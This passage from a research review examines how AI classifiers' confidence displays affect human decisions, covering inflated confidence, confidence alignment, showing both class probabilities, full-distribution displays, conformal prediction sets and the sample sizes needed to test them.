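The best values for the simulated person included a large β, so participants in the test never saw advice close to 50%. Some received the original confidence and others the inflated version, with about 50 people for each task. Inflated confidence improved final accuracy in nearly all tasks. In a British replication, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data (p = .009).

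These results and those of Li and colleagues can both be right, because people in the two experiments made different mistakes. The table compares the accuracy of people alone, people with ordinary advice, and the advice itself. The figures for people in the first four rows come from the first round of data collection by Vodrahalli and colleagues, when the advice included small random variations.

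| Task | People alone | People with ordinary advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| City, two options | 71% | 77% | 87% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Income | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| City, three options (Li and colleagues) | 65% | about 77% | 70% |

In the painting task, people with ordinary advice were 14 points less accurate than the advice. They followed it too rarely, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with the calibrated adviser were about 7 points more accurate than the AI. They were combining its answers with their own knowledge, and pushing them toward the AI mainly made them give up right answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger improvements in the two tasks with the more accurate advice, which supports this explanation.

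A designer therefore has to know whether users follow the advice too little or too much. Cao and colleagues' participants were 53% accurate alone and 67% accurate with an AI that was right in 80% of cases, so they would probably have gained from inflated confidence. A fraud analyst who has information from the customer may be more like the people in the last row. Even where inflated confidence improves accuracy, it makes very damaging errors harder to catch.

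Inflated figures also cannot be used as probabilities. In the earlier referral example, the doctor should refer any patient whose chance of cancer is above 20%. If a lesion is benign with 70% probability, the chance of cancer is 30% and she should refer the patient. But if the software inflates the 70% to 86%, the chance of cancer appears to be 14% and she will send the patient home. The method might therefore raise the share of correct labels in an experiment and still lead her to miss more cancers.

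Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead users, and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. They also assume that users don't change over time, but people might discover that predictions labeled "96%" are right only 90% of the time. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who knew that the adviser was overconfident trusted even its sound predictions less, which suggests that these users would too. Li and colleagues also worry that companies could adjust the stated confidence to steer users toward choices that harm them.

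### How the AI's confidence changes the user's own

An analyst has to weigh the classifier's confidence against her own to decide whether to follow a prediction. In the skin-lesion experiment, each additional point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of switching by about 4%, so someone 20 points more confident had less than half the odds of switching. Weighing the two works only if the analyst's confidence reflects her own chance of being right.

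Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own answers may partly reflect the AI's confidence. They asked 270 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000, in three rounds of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone in the first round, with an AI in the second and alone again in the third. In every round, they gave their answer and confidence for each case before seeing any AI output for it. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

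The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second round, a moderate effect. It grew a little in the third round, without the AI, but stayed smaller than at the start. This happened whether the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or the decision maker with a human observer.

Participants' accuracy without the AI's help was about 64%, with no significant change between rounds, so self-confidence close to 80% was about 16 points too high. The AI's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated to its own accuracy, but it was too high for participants who adopted it as their own.

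Feedback weakened the effect. When people learned after each case whether they had been right, the gap in the third round was no longer significantly smaller than in the first. The shift persisted almost in full among people without feedback. Many real users don't get immediate feedback either. A bank may not find out for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

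The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group worked alone in the second round. Some of the shift could therefore come from practice or from growing used to the confidence scale. The partial return in the third round is a sign that the AI caused at least part of the shift. Including a group whose AI averaged 60% confidence would have tested this better, because its members' own confidence should have moved toward 60% if the AI was the cause.

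The shift also complicates comparisons between two displays, because participants who use a one-class display before a both-class display carry the confidence they picked up from the first to the second. Researchers can avoid this by giving each display to a different group, or at least by varying the order.

### One error in two figures

With two classes, an analyst can't detect or correct an error in one confidence figure by checking it against the other, because the two always add up to 100%. If the first is 10 points too high, the second is 10 points too low.

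The participants who failed to recognize an overconfident adviser would thus have learned nothing about its accuracy from seeing its confidence in the other class. Seeing an explicit chance of error might have made them more cautious, but that chance would also have been too low.

Before adding a line to the screen, a bank should therefore compare its model's stated confidence with its accuracy on recent payments.

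## With two classes, does adding the other probability change decisions?

Suppose the bank has confirmed that the first figure is accurate. Testing whether a second figure helps would require showing one group of analysts "fraud, 70%" and another "fraud 70%, not fraud 30%", with everything else the same, and counting how often each group follows wrong advice. No experiment that clearly does this has turned up, though one may exist, for example in medical research on how to explain risks to patients.

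Researchers have mostly compared showing the probability of the predicted label with showing no probability, rather than with showing the probabilities of both classes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tested the predicted label's probability this way. According to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), giving that probability is the most common way to show a model's uncertainty.

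### One estimate in three forms

The hiring experiment by Sánchez Olszewski comes closest to testing this, because one of its groups saw both probabilities. He recruited 750 native English speakers online from the United States and Britain to play recruiters deciding whether to interview business-school graduates. For each candidate, they saw grades, specialization, work experience and an employability test score, followed by the AI's estimate. After five training candidates, everyone judged the same ten candidates in random order.

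The estimates came from a simple statistical classifier trained on real records of which graduates had found jobs. It was 83% accurate. Participants saw its output in one of three forms, shown here for a training candidate called Olivia.

| Frame | Estimate for Olivia | People |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 46% probability of success | 243 |
| Failure | 54% probability of failure | 258 |
| Both | 46% probability of success, 54% probability of failure | 248 |

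The third group saw the two figures side by side in a table. A randomly chosen half of that group saw the failure figure first. Sánchez Olszewski also varied the AI's name and picture.

He counted a decision as agreement if a participant invited a candidate with at least a 50% probability of success or turned down one with less. He ran the analysis three times because many participants had failed attention checks, which were factual questions about a candidate on the screen.

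| Participants included | People | p-value for framing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 749 | .31 |
| Passed at least one check | 675 | .62 |
| Passed both checks | 360 | .60 |

Framing made no significant difference to agreement in any of the three analyses. The study does not report the agreement rate for each frame, so the size and direction of any difference are unknown.

More than half of the participants failed at least one check, and they may not have read the AI's figures carefully either. The share who passed both checks was 55% in the failure group, 42% in the success group and 46% in the group that saw both figures (chi-squared test, p = .01). The frame may have affected how closely people read, in which case the three groups are no longer comparable in the analysis of the 360 people who passed.

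### What the agreement rate can hide

The experiment measured agreement with the AI, not over-reliance, because Sánchez Olszewski did not analyse right and wrong predictions separately. The model was right 83% of the time, so usually only one or two of the ten predictions would be wrong. Even a large change in how often people agreed with those would barely have affected the overall agreement rate.

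His test of the AI's name and picture suggests that agreement rates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With about 245 people per frame, he would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in agreement, so he could have missed a smaller one. If two of the ten predictions were wrong and people treated correct advice the same way, over-reliance would have to fall by 20 points to lower agreement by 4 points.

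Agreement is also a poor measure of framing effects. Suppose five of the ten candidates had a success probability above 50% and five below, and the success frame raised the invitation rate by 10 points for all of them. An invitation counts as agreement for the first five and disagreement for the other five, so agreement rises by 10 points in the first group and falls by 10 points in the second. Overall agreement stays the same even though the invitation rate has increased.

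Invitation rates would have shown whether there was a framing effect. Without them, it is unclear whether the details about each candidate prevented one, as Sánchez Olszewski suspects.

If seeing both figures had made people more sceptical of the AI in general, they would have disagreed with it more often about both strong and weak candidates, and the effects would not have cancelled out. The result is therefore some evidence that showing both probabilities does not greatly reduce overall reliance.

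The two single-figure frames also differ from a one-class display, which always shows the probability of the predicted class. For Olivia, a one-class display would show "failure, 54%", which only the failure group saw. For a candidate with an 82% chance of success, it would show "success, 82%", which only the success group saw, while the failure group saw just the 18% chance that the prediction was wrong.

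Anyone with the data could test this directly by comparing, for each candidate, the people who saw only the predicted outcome's probability with those who saw both probabilities. The remaining group would show how people react to the chance of error alone. The comparison would be fair because everyone judged the same ten candidates and the frames were randomly assigned, but it would include very few wrong predictions.

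### Uncertainty displays on three real datasets

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that showing people the AI's uncertainty made their decisions more accurate. Their first experiment had 445 participants and used three real datasets on census incomes, German credit and students' results. Each participant made 40 two-class judgements, such as whether a student would pass or fail, and learned the right answer after each one. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a graphic of its uncertainty. The AI was right about 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset.

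Participants who saw the prediction were much more accurate than those who worked alone. Those who also saw the graphic were more accurate still, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). Since the groups were of similar size, the test statistics imply that the graphic added about a quarter as much accuracy as the prediction did. The graphic also brought people's confidence in their answers closer to their accuracy and did not measurably slow them down.

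This does not show that a second probability helps, even if the graphic brought both outcomes to mind. The comparison group saw no uncertainty information, and no group saw only the predicted class's probability, so that probability alone could account for the whole improvement.

Higher accuracy also doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice less often. Only 7 of the 148 participants who saw the graphic were more accurate than the AI, so most would have been more accurate if they had followed it more often. Suppose the AI is right in 33 of 40 cases and wrong in 7. Someone who follows two more of the right predictions and one more of the wrong ones gets one more answer correct overall, but her over-reliance rises by 14 percentage points.

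In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues showed some participants a single probability and others a range, drawn either as a needle or as a set of dots. The range came from running the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. Neither the range nor the drawing style made a significant difference to accuracy.

That result is mildly discouraging for the both-class display. The range gave users information they couldn't work out from a single probability, and it still did not help. The second probability, which they can get by subtraction, seems less promising. However, the two additions serve different purposes, since the range shows how stable the estimate is and the second probability draws attention to the other outcome.

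Marusich and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but the check they report can't show this. They calculated a Brier score for the altered copies of each case and found low scores where the model was right and high scores where it was wrong. If the copies all get about the same probability *p* for the true class, the score is (1 − *p*)². This is below 0.25 whenever *p* is above 50%, which is also when a two-class model is right. So the same pattern would appear even if predictions made with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time.

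They had few earlier studies to build on. They write that most relied on qualitative or subjective assessments, citing work by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) on how lay people interpret uncertainty as an example. Such assessments can show how people understand a display, but not whether it leads them to accept fewer of the classifier's errors.

### An experiment that varies only the second figure

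A clean test would randomly assign people to two groups and use the same model and cases for both. Both groups would see "fraud, 70%" in the same place and type size, and one group would also see "not fraud, 30%" below it. The predicted class should always come first, because swapping the order, as Sánchez Olszewski did, would also change which figure people read first.

The researchers would have to avoid revealing the second probability to the group that sees only one. If the instructions explain that 70% confidence means 30 errors in 100 cases, both groups learn to think about the chance of error. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) has a procedure that could otherwise serve as a template. In each of 20 cases, participants judged a person's income, saw the AI's suggestion with or without its confidence, and made a final decision. But they also rated their own confidence from 50% to 100%, and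 were told that they might want to flip their prediction if their confidence was below 50%. That advice reminds people that the two probabilities are linked. If Windschitl is right that a percentage scale alone makes people consider the other outcome, even asking for a rating could shrink the difference between the groups, so participants should only choose "fraud" or "not fraud".

The stated confidence has to be accurate too. Forty cases per person would be enough for a simple calibrated set:

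| Both-class display | Cases | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 70% and 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 90% and 10% | 10 | 1 |

The model is right in 30 of the 40 cases, which matches its average confidence of 75%. The researchers could also check whether the second figure matters more at 60% confidence than at 90%, as we would expect if it works by making the chance of error visible. They should draw each person's cases from a larger pool, as Marusich and colleagues did by giving each participant 40 of 50 cases. Otherwise, the result could depend on a few unusual errors, as it did in the skin-lesion experiment by Cao and colleagues.

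A one-stage procedure suits this test best, because answering before seeing the prediction might weaken the anchoring that the second probability is supposed to counter. A two-stage procedure would also need more cases if the analysis counted only those where the first answer differed from the prediction. In the skin-lesion experiment, first answers differed from wrong advice in 86 of 150 judgements. At that rate, getting ten usable judgements per person would take about 17 wrong predictions, or about 70 cases with a model that is right 75% of the time.

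Two more groups could help explain any effect. One would see "fraud, 70%; could also be not fraud", and the other would see "fraud, wrong 30 times out of 100". If either display worked as well as showing both classes, designers would know which part of the second line mattered.

### How many people it would take

Suppose people follow 40% of wrong advice with the one-class display and 33% with the both-class display. The number of wrong-advice judgements needed in each group is approximately

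$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of over-reliance. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. With these rates,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.240 + 0.221)}{0.0049} \approx 740$$

This would be enough if every judgement came from a different person. Judgements from the same person tend to be similar, because some people follow the classifier almost always and others almost never. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. At a value of 0.2, stable differences between people account for a fifth of the variation, and a study with *m* judgements per person needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.2 times as many judgements. For ten judgements per person the factor is 2.8, so each group needs about 2,070 judgements, or 207 people.

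Giving each person more cases saves fewer people than one might expect:

| Wrong predictions per person | Total cases per person, with a model that is right 75% of the time | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 444 |
| 5 | 20 | 266 |
| 10 | 40 | 207 |
| 20 | 80 | 178 |

Increasing the number of cases from 40 to 80 reduces the required size of each group by only 29 people. The first row also shows that the hiring experiment was too small to answer this question. It had about 250 people per frame and would have needed about 444 if two of its ten predictions were wrong.

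The correlation of 0.2 is a guess that a pilot study should check. If each person sees ten wrong predictions, the study would need 141 people per group at a correlation of 0.1 and 274 at 0.3. With the two extra groups added, each of the four groups needs about 276 people if researchers compare all three alternatives with the one-class display and divide the 5% significance level between the comparisons.

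A 7-point fall in over-reliance may be optimistic, because users can work out the second probability themselves and support theory predicts little effect with only two classes. Detecting a fall from 40% to 37% would take about 1,150 people per group. With 207 per group, the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate close to zero would make a 7-point fall implausible but could not rule out a 3-point one.

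Changes in under-reliance are harder to measure precisely enough. In the 40-case design, a 7-point fall in over-reliance gives each person 0.7 more correct answers on the ten wrong predictions. A 2.3-point rise in under-reliance would cancel this gain, because there are three times as many right predictions to reject. If people normally reject 20% of right advice and the intraclass correlation is again 0.2, an experiment with 207 people per group would measure the change in under-reliance only to within about 3.7 points. It could therefore detect the fall in over-reliance without showing whether decisions had become more accurate. Measuring the change in under-reliance to within 2.3 points would take about 510 people per group.

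## With many classes, does showing the alternatives help?

A second confidence figure is redundant only when there are two classes. Suppose an app sorts photographs of birds into twelve species. For a photo of a warbler, it gives 45% to reed warbler, 40% to marsh warbler and 1.5% to each of the other ten species. For a photo of a gull, it gives 45% to herring gull and 5% to each of the other eleven. A one-class display shows "45%" for both photos, and users can't work out how the remaining 55% is divided.

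The difference matters to users who can add their own information. Reed and marsh warblers look almost identical but sing differently. A birdwatcher who heard the song and can rule out marsh warbler should raise her estimate for reed warbler from 45% to 75%, because the remaining species, including reed warbler, had only 60% between them. If she rules out one of the eleven alternatives to herring gull, her estimate for the gull rises only from 45% to 47%. With a full-distribution display, she can see that one check would resolve much of the uncertainty about the warbler, but that no single check would resolve much of it for the gull.

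The alternatives can also help after she has decided to reject a prediction. She still has eleven species to choose from, so her over-reliance can fall without any gain in accuracy. A list of likely alternatives might lead her to the right species, or to another wrong one if the right one isn't near the top. Support theory gives another reason to expect larger effects than with two classes, since people give more weight to alternatives that are named.

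### Sixteen shaded buttons

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared showing people every class with showing them only the top class. Each of their 135 participants sorted 192 photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, clock and truck. The researchers had distorted most of the photographs to make them harder to recognize. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer.

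For 66 participants, the advice was a grid of all 16 classes, with darker green for higher confidence. For the other 69, the grid highlighted only the top class, always in the same green. Each person worked with one of three classifiers.

| Classifier's accuracy | Odds of a correct final answer with the shaded grid | Odds of switching with the shaded grid |
|---|---|---|
| Below that of people alone | 23% lower | 56% higher |
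| Similar to that of people alone | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| Above that of people alone | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Changes in odds look larger than changes in percentages. If 80% of final answers were right with the top class alone, the shaded grid would raise that to 82% with the best classifier and lower it to about 75% with the worst. If people switched in 20% of cases with the top class alone, the grid would lower that to 15% with the best classifier and raise it to 28% with the worst. Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first answers with every classifier and both displays, so even the worst classifier's advice helped when shown in the shaded grid, though less than when only the top class was shown.

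The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if each of the roughly 8,000 judgements for each classifier had come from a different person, but each participant made 192 of them. If stable differences between people accounted for even 5% of the variation, the intervals should be about three times as wide, and neither difference in accuracy would be statistically significant.

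The shaded grid also added confidence and alternatives at the same time, since people who saw only the top class weren't shown the classifier's confidence in it. A single button shaded to match that confidence might have worked just as well as the full grid, because earlier experiments found that showing confidence in the predicted class alone can change when people switch.

Poor calibration may explain the harm done by the worst classifier. Its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than the other two classifiers' did, so people could have accepted its errors because they saw dark shades. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of low accuracy, since the same classifier had both faults.

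The switching results don't measure over-reliance, because the researchers counted changes of answer without separating right advice from wrong. They also seem to have counted any change, so a participant with the shaded grid who changed to the AI's second-ranked class would count as switching. With the middle classifier, people switched more often but were no more accurate, which fits a mixture of good and bad switches. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe the fall in switching with the best classifier as reduced over-reliance. That is plausible because accuracy rose too, but people would also switch less if they ignored more right advice.

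The same researchers first used the shaded grid in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). The 132 participants were more accurate with the grid than without AI, even when the classifier was worse than they were, and they did not simply copy its top class. But no group saw the top class alone, so the experiment can't show whether the other fifteen shades helped.

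### Seven diagnoses for a skin lesion

Clinicians benefited much more from a full-distribution display in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). Most of the 302 participants were dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Each batch of 28 images contained four examples of each of seven conditions, three of which were malignant. Participants diagnosed the images first without help and then with one of four kinds of support.

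| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

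The comparison with the malignancy figure is weaker evidence for showing every class than it looks, because that figure is not a one-class display. "Malignant, 84%" covers three of the seven conditions and leaves the doctor to choose between them, while the full list shows her which condition the AI rates most likely. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of support should fit the task, and suggest that a malignancy figure may be useful for a two-way decision such as whether to take a biopsy.

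No group saw only the leading diagnosis and its probability, which might have helped as much as showing all seven probabilities. In tests on the full set of benchmark images, the AI correctly identified an average of 77.7% of the cases of each condition. Since the batches contained equal numbers of each condition, a doctor who always copied the leading diagnosis would have been right about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the participants who saw all seven probabilities.

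Some signs suggest that participants used the rest of the list. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the AI's first choice. But when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice, the AI had usually ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to change their minds when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than theirs. A doctor might reasonably treat a close second place as support for her own view and a probability near zero as a reason to reconsider.

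But the same pattern could have appeared without the list. A diagnosis that the AI ranks second usually fits the image better than one it ranks sixth, so a doctor has more reason to keep it even if she never learns its rank.

Tschandl and colleagues also tested a faulty AI. They took images that the AI had diagnosed correctly and rearranged its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Among 155 raters, normal AI support raised accuracy by a median of 9.5%, while the faulty version lowered it by a median of 6.3%. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, lost accuracy even though they saw all seven probabilities.

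This was a harsher test than ordinary use. When a real classifier is wrong, it often ranks the right class second, where a user might notice it. Moving the highest probability to a random diagnosis could leave the right one anywhere on the list. It also gave wrong diagnoses the high confidence the AI normally had when it was right. The result is a good guide to what a broken or badly misled system might do, but we can't infer much from it about whether a full list helps people catch a working system's usual mistakes.

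### Listing every plausible class

Designers can show users a prediction set, which lists only the plausible classes, instead of a probability for every class. The set's length varies from case to case, and designers choose in advance how often it may leave out the right class. They usually build it with conformal prediction, which uses a classifier's past results to decide which classes to include.

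Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use a simple version. Suppose the designers of the bird app accept an error rate of 20% and have nine photos of known species that they did not use to train the model. (Real systems use hundreds or thousands.)

1. They note the probability that the model gives to the true species in each photo. Suppose these are 92%, 85%, 80%, 71%, 60%, 55%, 45%, 30% and 12%.
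2. They subtract each probability from 1 to get a score, which is higher when the model did worse. The scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.29, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88.
3. They choose a cut-off. With *n* photos and an error rate of α, it is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counted from the lowest. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
4. For a new photo, the app lists every species whose score is no higher than the cut-off. Here, that means every species with a probability of at least 30%.

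In symbols, if *p*ᵧ is the probability of species *y* and *q* is the cut-off, the set is

$$C = \{\,y : 1 - p_y \le q\,\}$$

If new photos come from the same source as the nine, sets built this way will contain the true species at least 80% of the time. This share, called coverage, is an average over many photos, so it may be higher for some kinds of bird and lower for others.

For the warbler photo, the app would list reed warbler and marsh warbler. For the gull photo, it would list only herring gull, because no other species reaches 30%. That is misleading, because a single name makes the identification look certain when the app gives herring gull only a 45% chance.

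Another version avoids this by adding up probabilities. The score for each known photo is the total probability of the species from the top of the ranking down to the true one. If the cut-off turns out to be 85%, the app lists species in order until their total reaches 85%. The warbler photo still gets two species (45% + 40%), but the gull photo now gets nine (45% + eight at 5% each). Users can then judge the model's uncertainty from the length of the list.

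Prediction sets add little in a two-class task. A set containing only "fraud" is just a prediction, and from a set containing both "fraud" and "not fraud", the analyst learns only that the model's confidence was too low to rule out either class.

Even with many classes, a set contains less information than the probabilities behind it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a set may be better than a single prediction with a confidence figure at showing that several labels fit the available information. But it points out that theory does not fully determine how someone should use a set to make a decision. If the screen in the earlier referral example listed only "benign" and "cancer", the doctor couldn't tell whether the chance of cancer was above her 20% threshold.

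### Fewer alternatives when the model is sure

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether lists that vary in length work better than fixed-length lists. They recruited 450 people for three tasks.

| Task | Classes | Model's top class was right | Right class was in the model's top three | Average length of prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
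| Name an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 2.49 |
| Classify a name in a sentence, e.g. as a company or an athlete | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 1.82 |

When the model's top class was wrong, the right class came second or third in 70% of cases in the photo task, 83% in the emotion task and 81% in the name task (middle columns). A user who could recognize the right class among these alternatives would avoid most of the model's errors.

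In each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 always saw the model's top three classes, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers made both kinds of list about equally likely to contain the right class. The screen showed that likelihood, but not the probability of each class or how the model ranked them. Participants learned the right answer after each judgement.

People shown prediction sets were significantly more accurate than those shown three-class lists in all three tasks, and also more accurate than people without AI. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three classes.

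But no group saw the model's top class alone, which might have helped people more. The researchers also hid the order of the classes, so participants couldn't see which one the model ranked highest. Always choosing that class would have made them more accurate in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, it would have been right 67% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people with prediction sets. The model alone also did better than people with prediction sets in the name task, but worse in the photo task.

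Prediction sets had an advantage over three-class lists mostly because they showed fewer alternatives. They helped most when they contained only one class, so that users saw a single class without a confidence figure. In those cases, a three-class list adds two classes that are probably wrong. Cresswell and colleagues also tried longer prediction sets in the emotion task, averaging 2.77 classes instead of 2.49. Fewer sets contained a single class, and participants' accuracy fell to 56.9%, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

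The screen showed how often the prediction set would contain the right answer, and participants chose from the set about that often. In the emotion task, both rates were 92%. People shown three-class lists chose from them slightly more often than the stated rate in every task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may better convey when to trust them. The matching percentages are weak evidence of that, because the 8% of sets that participants rejected may not have been the ones that lacked the right answer.

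### One label, ten labels or a set

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of showing alternatives. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the income experiment.) Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. They saw the advice alongside each photograph and answered once.

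The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One had no AI support, one saw the AI's top label with its confidence, one saw the ten most likely labels with the confidence in each, and one saw a prediction set without confidence figures. The one-label and ten-label groups both saw the confidence in the top label, so they differed mainly in whether they also saw the other nine labels and their confidence figures. The shaded-grid and skin-lesion experiments lacked this comparison.

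Overall, showing ten labels instead of one made almost no difference to accuracy. Participants were right 41% of the time without AI, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with a prediction set.

These averages combine large differences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues used both clean images and images they had corrupted with effects such as blur, snow and frost. They also sorted the images by difficulty for the model and by the length of the prediction set. The table gives participants' accuracy and, in brackets, the share of images for which the display contained the right label.

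| Images | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 56% (40%) | 65% (100%) | 74% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 90% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 80% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

The third row is the best evidence that alternatives can help people avoid being misled by wrong advice. The AI's top label was wrong for all of these images. People who saw only that label were right 17% of the time, less often than people without AI (24%). Those who saw ten labels were right 36% of the time, about twice as often as those who saw one. These figures measure accuracy rather than over-reliance, since a participant who rejected the AI's label could still choose another wrong one.

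In the last row, showing the alternatives lowered accuracy. People with ten labels were right 30% of the time, compared with 41% for people with one label and 52% for people without AI. The top label was wrong for nine of the ten images, and the ten-label list did not contain the right label for eight of them, so the longer list gave people more wrong answers to choose from.

This may be because a list of ten labels persuaded participants that the right one was among them, whereas those who saw a single doubtful label seem to have looked for a better one. On clean images, 95% of those who saw ten labels took all of their answers from the list, while only 39% of those who saw one label always accepted it. People with one label were also much more likely to search among related labels for a better match.

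Showing ten labels may also lower accuracy when the advice is right. For the easy corrupted images, the AI's top label was always correct, and accuracy was 4 points lower with ten labels than with one, though that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real and the 19-point gain in the third row is typical of cases with wrong advice, showing ten labels would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one in six predictions were wrong. The experiment easily met that condition because 12 of each person's 16 images were corrupted.

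Designers can estimate in advance whether a list of alternatives is likely to help by checking how often the top class is wrong and how often the list then includes the right one. If the list seldom includes it, showing the list may make people less likely to look elsewhere.

The results for particular kinds of image are tentative, because each row for hard images covers only ten images and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between images. A few unusual photographs could therefore have produced much of the difference between the last two rows. The images with longer sets were also easier. Without AI, people recognized 52% of them, compared with 24% of those with shorter sets.

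Prediction sets did best on all three kinds of hard image in the table, though some of the sets would be impractically large at work. The sets for the corrupted images in the last row contained 91 labels on average and included the right one for nine images out of ten, but people who used them were no more accurate than people without AI. The coverage guarantee did not apply to these images because the designers had built the sets from clean ones. Coverage happened to stay high for the images chosen, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether large sets would still help if coverage fell.

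### Keeping people to the list

If users often reject a list that contains the right class, designers can restrict them to choosing from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this on 2,751 people, who classified photographs with the help of such lists, called prediction sets. Some people could choose only from the list, while others could choose any class, though the instructions encouraged them to keep to the list. The restricted group was more accurate.

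When people could choose an answer outside the set, they seem to have lost more right answers than they gained. The matching percentages that Cresswell and colleagues found should therefore be read with caution, because people may go outside the set about as often as they should without knowing when to do so.

But if users must choose from a set that leaves out the right class in 10% of cases, they will be wrong in all of those cases, whatever they know. Restricting the choice may still be worthwhile for volunteers who label distorted photographs and know nothing that the model doesn't. It would be less worthwhile for the birdwatcher, who may have heard the song of a species that isn't on the list. Restriction also doesn't help people recognize wrong advice, since they can't reject it.

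### Who gains from a set

Specialists may benefit from sets too. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists advice on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One group received a single interpretation of each recording, and the other received a set of possible interpretations. The researchers staged the advice to look as if it came from a working AI system.

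Cardiologists who received sets were significantly more accurate. The difference was moderate in complex cases (0.53 standard deviations) and somewhat larger among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (0.67). Short explanations of the advice improved accuracy further. This experiment is more relevant to professional use than those with online volunteers, and it compares several answers directly with one. However, a set can contain the right interpretation when a single answer is wrong, so the size of the benefit depends on how often the staged advice was wrong and what the sets contained. The experiment also tested naming the alternatives rather than showing a probability for each.

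An average improvement can also hide unequal benefits. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that prediction sets, compared with no AI support, improved people's accuracy more on cases from some groups than on cases from others. Giving every group the same coverage, a common proposal for making such a system fair, made these differences larger.

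Equalizing coverage can help users more with one group than another because it changes the lengths of the sets. Suppose a model recognizes emotions less accurately in older people than in younger ones, so its sets contain the right emotion less often for older people. To equalize coverage while keeping the average the same, designers have to lengthen the sets for older people and shorten those for younger people. Users choose more accurately from short sets, so their accuracy improves more for younger people, even though the sets are now equally likely to contain the right answer for both groups. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets similar in length instead.
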